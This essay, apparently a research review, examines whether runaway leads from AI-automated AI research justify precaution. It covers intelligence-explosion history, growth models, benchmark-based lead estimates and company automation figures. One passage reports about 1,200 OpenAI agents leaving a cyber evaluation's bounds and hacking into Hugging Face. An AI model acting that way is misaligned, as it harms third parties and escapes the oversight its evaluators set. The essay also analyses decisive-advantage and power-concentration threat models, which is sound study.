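# Runaway leads from automated AI research as a reason for precaution

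## The argument and the terms it needs

A *runaway lead* is an advantage over rivals that keeps widening because the leading developer's own AI systems speed up its research. AI companies already use their models to write code and help build the next ones. If AI came to do most of that work, the company with the best AI would improve its AI fastest, and a head start of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. Some people argue that a company in this position has a reason to be careful even if its model works as intended.

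The argument has five claims:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI researchers and engineers, in part or in full. This is *research automation*.
2. Research automation makes AI progress faster.
3. Faster progress widens the leader's *capability lead*, the distance between its best systems, released or not, and those of its nearest rival.
4. A wide lead provokes attack, speeds up racing, or brings about *illegitimate power concentration*, in which a person or small group gains control over others outside lawful and accountable procedures.
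5. The leader should therefore take precautions as AI takes over its research, even if its model is aligned (it does what its makers intend) and secure (nobody can steal it).

Claims 1 to 4 are predictions, while claim 5 is advice that also assumes precautions would reduce the danger enough to outweigh their drawbacks. They might not, because a leader that slows down may be overtaken by a less careful competitor. So a company also has to consider its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds given what other developers are doing anyway.

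### From Good to Bostrom

The first two claims are about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) described a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good favoured building such a machine early and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on it. His proviso was that the machine should be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He worried about the gap between machines and people, and in his famous passage on the explosion he did not ask who would own the machine or what the owner's rivals might do about it.

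In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether an intelligence explosion might carry one project so far ahead of its rivals that it gained a *decisive strategic advantage*. He used the term for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination", meaning that its holder could impose its will on everyone else.

His answer depended on how long the explosion lasts compared with the gap between the leading projects when it begins. If it lasts days, the first project will probably finish before the second starts, whereas many projects would go through an explosion lasting decades at the same time. For comparison, he looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the first satellites, and found that the runner-up arrived one to sixty months after the leader.

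Bostrom gave a numerical example of an intermediate case. Suppose the climb from human-level AI to strong superintelligence takes twelve months, and one project starts six months before its rival. Progress is slow for the first nine months because people still do most of the improving. The project then reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and the rest of the climb takes only three months. When the leader finishes at month twelve, the rival is still in its slow phase, three months from its own crossover.

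The lead in this example stays at six months throughout, but the difference in ability between the two systems on a given day grows. A lead can therefore run away in capability without growing in time, so anyone estimating a lead should specify which of the two they are measuring.

Bostrom also anticipated part of the fourth claim. He wrote that a project with a decisive advantage could disable its competitors, and that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire by theft or threats.

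Many people found it implausible that a single project could outrun the world. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the usual objection, which it paraphrases as follows: sudden jumps in technology are very rare, one project is unlikely to out-invent everybody else combined, trade and theft spread new techniques, and coalitions form against a frontrunner. Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't depend on a sudden jump, but it assumes that the runner-up learns too little from the leader during those twelve months to catch up. He knew that imitation helps laggards, but he suspected that a follower who fell too far behind would no longer understand what it was trying to copy. How quickly techniques leak from one company to the next is therefore one of the argument's cruxes.

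### The argument in its current form

Nearly all of the chain now appears in one paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper begins with how far research automation has gone. It cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its R&D work that AI completes on its own while people supervise only from a distance, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% that August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believes that by its own metrics it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Both companies are assessing their own progress. OpenAI also wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous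 self-improvement "is not happening today". On this evidence the first claim is partly true, and its full version remains a forecast.

The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe runs mainly through software, meaning algorithms, data and code. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. This larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which add further to the company's research capacity.

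Four frictions work against the feedback loop. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up scarce computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more, however capable the human or AI researchers are. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome these frictions, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise describes the empirical evidence as limited and the early signs as suggestive.

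*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains the strongest version of the third claim. It describes a "dominance doctrine" in which one actor wins the race and keeps control of what it has built. On this view, once AI's own ability sets the pace of research, the gap between the leader and everyone else "could only grow over time", and any small lead at that moment becomes insurmountable. The argument needs only a much weaker claim. Chan and colleagues write only that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

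They add that this prospect could give rivals a reason to take or threaten preemptive action. The more exact term is *preventive attack*, meaning sabotage or force that aims to stop a rival before its lead becomes decisive. A government that expects a rival to gain a runaway lead may attack before anyone knows whether the rival would have gained one, so this part of the fourth claim could come true even if the third is false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) places the same fear in a tradition, going back to Thucydides, that treats uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power as a cause of war.

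Within a country, the worry is about whoever controls the systems. Chan and colleagues write that people with privileged or secret access could use them to influence key decision-makers, and that in the longer run, automating state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator whose army and police force are machines that follow every order. In its most extreme scenario, one country, company or person holds almost all global power.

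This part of the chain is open to serious doubt. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that AI progress in fields that favour defence might make the world more stable. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability between states. Almost nothing so far addresses the fifth claim. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers obtain visibility into research automation and find ways to steer it. Concluding that a company should restrain itself because it is winning requires a further step.

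### A dangerous lead and a dangerous model

This argument sets aside three other dangers of research automation. A model may act against its makers, as roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents did when they left the bounds of a cyber evaluation and, according to Chan and colleagues, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders may misuse a model, for instance to help make a biological weapon. Thieves may copy a model and run it themselves.

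A company that solved all of these problems would still have its lead, and the lead might even be worth more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to stay in control of the most powerful systems, and it counts the risk of losing control as a reason to think such an advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. By the same reasoning, a company that learns to make its models reliably obedient removes one of the obstacles to dominance. Better security also helps protect the lead, because a rival that steals the leader's model narrows the gap between them.

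Alignment and security are still worthwhile, but a test showing that a model is obedient and well guarded does not show whether its owner's lead is dangerous. Judging that requires facts about other people, chiefly how far behind the rivals are, what they believe about the leader, and who inside the company can give the model orders.

### Safety frameworks and their vocabulary

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The policies started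 as voluntary commitments, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Most of these policies use *capability thresholds*. A threshold is a level of a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. The company tests its model and tightens its safeguards when the model reaches the threshold. Eight of the twelve policies also state conditions for halting development if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment and suitable security during development. A model at "Critical" also needs safeguards against harm during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

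A *research automation threshold* is the same device applied to AI's ability to do AI research. Six of the twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* list that ability among the threats they cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller developer Magic.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, which is why eleven of the twelve policies include measures against theft. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. This use matters most for runaway leads because, as Chan and colleagues note, systems that automate research are used inside the company first, and much of the automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

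Some frameworks cover companies' internal practices. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Preparedness Framework as doing so, and a separate Frontier Governance Framework as the public document for specific regulatory obligations. But the two most common protections in METR's survey are weight security and limits on the unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities. Because a company's own researchers are authorised users, the company could fully honour both commitments while its lead kept growing.

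### Evidence that can test the claims

Direct measurement can show how much AI research AI systems do, although most of the figures come from companies that choose what to publish. The effect on progress is harder to establish. *Research speed-up* is the number of times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI help. Researchers' productivity is a poor measure of it, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast does not make the field move four times as fast if her next experiment has to wait a week for available chips. Nobody can observe the same company developing the same models without AI, so economists use growth models instead. From historical data on how much extra research effort each advance has required, they estimate whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades.

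Growth models can also identify the conditions under which a head start widens. To check whether those conditions hold, researchers have to compare rival developers' systems at successive dates. They can do this for released models, but a capability lead also includes unreleased ones, and outsiders depend on what the owner discloses about those.

No experiment can reveal how a nuclear-armed government would react to a rival's runaway lead. Researchers can use strategic theory to work out when racing or striking would be rational, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows. They can also study a few rough historical parallels, such as the four years from 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In simulated races, they can vary conditions that were fixed in the historical cases, but the players have nothing real to lose. Studying the danger of illegitimate power concentration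 calls for threat analysis, which means listing who would have access to the systems, what they could do with them, and which laws or colleagues could stop them.

The advice to companies has to meet different tests. Developers' safety frameworks show whether they count their own lead as a danger or mention only the model, and examining the safeguards can show whether any of them would shrink a lead. The law determines what a company must tell a government when it crosses a research automation threshold. A company also earns money from the lead it is supposed to treat as a risk, so its public statements are weaker evidence of how it treats that lead than its decisions, especially decisions to delay a model or pause training when a competitor stood to gain.

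## Growth models of how a small lead could widen

Whether a lead can run away depends first on the software feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. Better software, including training methods and the tools around a model, lets a company run more copies of its best model, or more capable models, on the same chips. The company then uses them as automated researchers to look for the next improvement.

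Each software improvement enlarges the automated research staff, which speeds up progress, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. Suppose a company has one automated researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the staff is growing.

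If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency after eight months. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many researchers then finish it in the same time.

### The returns parameter

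Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the loop as three equations:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the level of the software, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. R is total research effort, which combines the researchers' thinking, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C. The third equation represents full automation, since the amount of thinking rises in proportion to S. The constants a, b, c and d only set the units and the starting speed.

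The outcome depends on the exponents. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort at any one time yields less than double the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. α is the weight of thinking, as opposed to experiments, in total effort.

Davidson and Houlden hold C constant. The growth rate of the software is then proportional to S^(λα−β), and everything turns on whether λα is larger than β. They call the ratio of the two the returns to software research and development:

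r = λα / β

Each doubling of the software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. At exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a steady rate. Leaving compute aside, r is also the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past human research.

Eth and Davidson draw on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch compared this with growth in the number of people publishing in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought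 these figures left out techniques applied after a model's main training, as well as improvements that give a model new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones. They thought each of these might double r. Their best guess was that r is about 1 to 4.

Five months later, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%. The median is close to the dividing line and the range extends far on both sides of it, so whether progress would accelerate remains an open question. The historical data also come from years when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from the added computing power.

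### Two developers six months apart

These equations describe one developer. To see how the loop affects a lead, suppose two developers each advance one unit of capability a year, with the follower six months, or half a unit, behind. Suppose also that research automation makes progress four times faster once a developer crosses some threshold. The leader crosses first and advances two units in the next six months, while the follower advances half a unit and reaches the threshold. The gap is now two units, and it stops growing because both developers then advance at four units a year.

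Now suppose speed keeps rising with capability, so that dx/dt = 1 + x, where x is the distance past the threshold. After t years the leader has reached x = e^t − 1. The gap is about 1.1 units after one year, 2.9 after two and 7.9 after three, even though the follower stays six months behind.

Both results occur because the follower retraces the leader's path six months later, so the gap always equals the distance the leader has covered in the past six months. The gap grows while the leader accelerates, holds steady when the leader's speed is constant, and shrinks when the leader slows down.

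The returns parameter therefore determines what happens to a lead after the first jump in speed. The table below applies the rule to an illustration by Eth and Davidson. In their illustration, software doubles about four times a year before full automation, so a six-month lead equals two doublings. The first doubling after full automation takes one month. The calculation assumes that researchers work in parallel without waste and that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

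| Returns (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Lead when the follower reaches full automation | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3.8 doublings | It narrows to 1.7 doublings six months later |
| 1 | The same | 6 doublings | It stays at 6 doublings |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9.2 doublings | It widens until the software nears its limits |
| 3 | 37% shorter | The leader is already near the limits | The follower catches up if the leader can go no further |

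Even if r is below 1 and the feedback loop fades, the lead nearly doubles for a while, so finding that r is below 1 would not rule out a dangerous period. If r were 3, the leader would reach the limits of progress in under three months, before its rival had begun its own climb. The rival would later catch up by reaching the same limits, unless the leader had used the months in between to stop it.

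Davidson and Houlden ran simulations in which software progress first sped up by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They assumed that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, a range they call a massive uncertainty. With a fixed stock of chips, they found about a 60% chance that the loop would compress at least three years of total AI progress at the recent pace into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten.

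If the leader moved at a steady three times the recent pace, a six-month lead would equal a year and a half of ordinary progress by the time the follower reached full automation. At ten times the pace, it would equal five years. Davidson and Houlden measure progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by software efficiency, and which has lately grown about tenfold a year. The leader's advantage in effective compute would rise from roughly threefold today to about thirtyfold in the slower case and 100,000-fold in the faster one. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers.

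How large a widening gap looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the second two-developer example, if x measures the software itself, then 1 + x grows exponentially, which corresponds to r equal to 1. Once both developers have crossed the threshold, the leader's value of 1 + x stays about 1.65 times the follower's, even as the gap in units grows. If x instead counts doublings, a gap of 7.9 units after three years means the leader's software is about 240 times as good as the follower's. For the ratio to keep growing along with the gap in units, progress has to be faster than exponential.

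Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can outpace any exponential without ever becoming vertical, as in the example that counts doublings. He also finds vertical growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each trip around the loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. That is difficult if every new model needs a training run of several weeks. Phil Trammell wrote in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on how much work can proceed in parallel could also delay a singularity, even after AI has automated research.

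In these examples, the follower is never more than six months behind. For the lead to grow in time as well as in capability, the follower must advance more slowly than the leader did at the same level. Suppose it advances at four fifths of that speed once it crosses the threshold, perhaps because it has fewer chips. It then reaches the leader's two-year mark a year late, and the gap after three years is 12.7 units instead of 7.9. Such a slowdown could happen if the better model attracts customers and investors, letting the leader buy more computing power and leaving the follower with less when it reaches the same level.

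A lead measured in capability can run away if progress keeps accelerating and the follower cannot copy fast enough, but a lead measured in time runs away only if something also handicaps the follower.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

The main dispute about these models is how much the supply of chips limits automated research. An automated researcher can think of a new training method in seconds, but testing it on a large model takes computing power that every other researcher also wants. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test them, adding more researchers will mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

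Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and experiments have equal weight, and a company multiplies its researchers by 100 without buying more chips. With an elasticity of 1, research effort rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers can never take it past double. In the second case, r would fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, and the loop would stall. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity to 1 and describe this as an important assumption.

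The evidence does not settle which figure is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer and fewer experiments as the models grow.

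Eth and Davidson suggest several ways researchers could work around the shortage of chips. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop failed experiments early and analyse each result more thoroughly. It could also concentrate on fine-tuning and other work that needs few chips.

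The second of these workarounds fails if the best algorithms only show their value at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main phase of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. On an extreme reading, a company that stopped adding chips would soon stop benefiting from new algorithms. But the pattern may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to look for. Researchers who expect more chips every year have little reason to seek algorithms that don't need them, and they might find some if they faced a lasting shortage.

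An experiment by METR researchers gives some direct evidence of what happens when a company buys more AI labour. They paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. This suggests that current agents soon run out of easy ideas, although the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

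Davidson and Houlden report that two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden's own model predicts at least several successive tenfold gains. A developer could help settle the disagreement by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which managers estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

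Whether thinking can replace experiments affects both how fast the feedback loop would run and who would benefit from it. If it can, the company with the best model pulls ahead. Otherwise, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, which may be a rival with a slightly worse model.

### How much the follower can copy

The two developers in the example learn nothing from each other. In practice, researchers publish and talk, departing staff take what they know to competitors, and rivals study released models or train their own models on the outputs. Each of these passes some of the leader's progress on to the follower.

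The second version of the example, in which speed rises with capability, can include copying if the follower also gains k times the gap each year, on top of its own progress. Once both developers have crossed the threshold, the gap grows at a rate of 1 − k, so it widens only if capability adds to the lead faster than copying reduces it. The gap is about 0.65 units when the follower crosses, and without copying it reaches 7.9 units two and a half years later. With k at 0.5 it reaches only 2.3, with k at 1 it stays at 0.65, and with k at 2 it almost disappears.

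A steady leak is enough to close the gap in the first version, where automation makes progress four times faster and nothing accelerates after that. But when r is above 1 and the limits are far away, acceleration keeps increasing, and the loop eventually outpaces any fixed rate of copying.

Releasing a model can matter more than leaking ideas, because a rival may be able to use the model for its own research. In the fourfold version, if the leader releases its research-automating model after two months and the follower starts using it immediately, the gap stops growing at 1 unit instead of 2. A company that only deploys the model internally gives its rivals neither this help nor anything to imitate.

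Automation might slow the other leaks too. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, fewer of the leader's employees will understand them, so a follower will learn less by hiring those employees away. Bostrom suspects that a distant follower would no longer understand what it was copying, which would mean that k falls as the gap grows. But the follower also has AI researchers, which could help it work out how the leader's product was built. A model of one developer's growth cannot show which effect is stronger.

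### The estimates of 2026

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on the loop preliminary. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to quantify how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

They ask when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three responses:

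(algorithmic progress per unit of research growth) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first term by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get 6.5. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms therefore adds about seven points to the index. The second term then has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

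The available figures suggest that AI has raised productivity by less than the threshold of 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold.

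The threshold is itself uncertain, however. One estimate they list puts recent algorithmic progress at tenfold a year when it includes every stage of building a model. Using that figure in their formula, with research effort still tripling each year, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. Companies have published almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets, so outsiders can't tell which correction matters more.

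In a note for METR (2026) on the July version, two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The productivity gain from each point is probably also rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

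A lead could still be dangerous below this threshold. The threshold describes a loop that sustains itself without added resources, but real companies keep buying chips and hiring people. In the fourfold version of the two-developer example, the gap quadrupled without self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also question whether one number can describe what a leader gains. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and much more slowly at messier work. Even within AI research, it may speed up only some parts. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the total only halves, and the other process then limits further progress. They call this a growth spurt. During one, a company could be far ahead in software but have little advantage in anything that would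 help it dominate a rival.

Davidson and Houlden nevertheless warn that developers with small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in "effective capabilities and power over the world". Their equations model how research leads to capability and economic output, but they don't include a rival, so they cannot show how much power a given gap would give the leader. Such equations also cannot predict how a leader would behave. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to understand its new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. A leader that did pause, or that moved chips from research to paying customers, would widen its lead more slowly.

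## Measurements of current leads and of AI's contribution to research

The two developers in the growth models start six months apart. In public data the leading companies are usually closer than that, though these data cover only the AI models that outsiders can test.

The most useful yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026, because the tests that challenged GPT-4 are now too easy and today's tests would have been far too hard for it. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks by fitting one formula to all the results:

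expected score = σ(a · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose at a rate of roughly 15 points a year.

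### How long leads last

GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Both figures run through the end of June 2026.

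These figures track individual models, however, and a company can replace its leading model with a newer one. In Epoch's table, OpenAI took first place from Google in December 2025 and still held it in late June, after releasing three more models. So a company can lead for much longer than seven weeks, even if its lead stays small. In February, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that scored within 0.3 points of each other.

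The table below uses Epoch's scores to estimate each developer's lag, which is the time since any company first released a model that scored at least as high as the developer's best model.

| Developer | Best model by late June 2026 | Score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
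| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 151.4 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open weights) | 149.7 | 8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 8 months |

These lags are rough estimates. Epoch's uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 158 to 169, so Anthropic may not have been behind. Google's two-week lag is also out of date, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February and the top score had risen about six points by June.

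Anyone can download open-weight models, so the leader can't stop a rival from using them. Epoch has put their average lag at about four months, but recent lags look longer. Open-weight models reached GPT-5's score only in April 2026, eight months after its release.

Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, found a similar change in the Arena rankings, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. At the top, though, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 rating points of one another. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time.

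xAI comes second in that ranking and last in the table above. Arena voters judge answers to everyday requests, while Epoch's index leans on harder problems. Neither measures how well a model does AI research, which is what the runaway-lead argument depends on.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies can use new models internally before releasing them, so release dates understate the lead whenever the leader holds its models back longer than its rival does. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while the rival finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in June. The public sees a lead of one month when the real one is three. If the rival holds its models back longer, release dates overstate the lead.

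Delays of this length have happened before. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. It announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release.

The best look inside a company so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. They learned of three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists by their codenames: Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were better than anything the public had seen, according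 to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a commentary on the assessment. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

Including these internal models raises the estimated pace of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. METR examined only Anthropic, and nobody has published comparable scores for the unreleased models of OpenAI or Google, so the gap between the companies' best internal systems is unknown.

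### What researchers expect companies to do

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked interviewees, among other things, whether companies will hold back more as their models become better at research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

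According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The results section gives a weaker finding. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or government.

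In 12 interviews, people said that releasing a research-capable model would help competitors. In ten, they pointed out that chips serving customers can't run the company's own research. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

The main argument on the other side was also about money. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. In three interviews, people doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it tried, since employees leave, spies steal and rivals make the same discoveries.

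Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Far fewer had a runaway lead in mind. Power concentration came up in only six interviews, although the abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. In 18 interviews, people worried that automation would amplify every other danger. The sample wasn't random. Ten participants came through personal contacts and referrals, and researchers who have thought about an intelligence explosion were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing one. The study is therefore better evidence of the incentives that insiders perceive than of how common their views are.

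### How much of the research AI does

Developers have published several measures of research automation, which they chose and calculated themselves. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to look advanced.

Anthropic's broadest measure, which Chan and colleagues cite, is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" with only distant supervision. This share had reached 26% by August 2026, which does not mean that progress is 26% faster or that a quarter of the researchers have become unnecessary.

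Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. This figure measures lines of code, regardless of who had the idea for them or who checked them.

OpenAI's claim to have an "automated research intern" is about tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The ratio does not mean that agents did three quarters of the research, because an hour of agent running time is not equivalent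 to an hour of a researcher's work.

The same document gives evidence that the agents still depend on people. Their success rate generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents wrote research code, fixed infrastructure and monitored training runs, but very little of their output was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

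These figures are good evidence for the first claim in its partial form, since AI systems now do a large share of the work of building and running AI research at two leading companies. None of the figures comes close to showing that AI could do all of it.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

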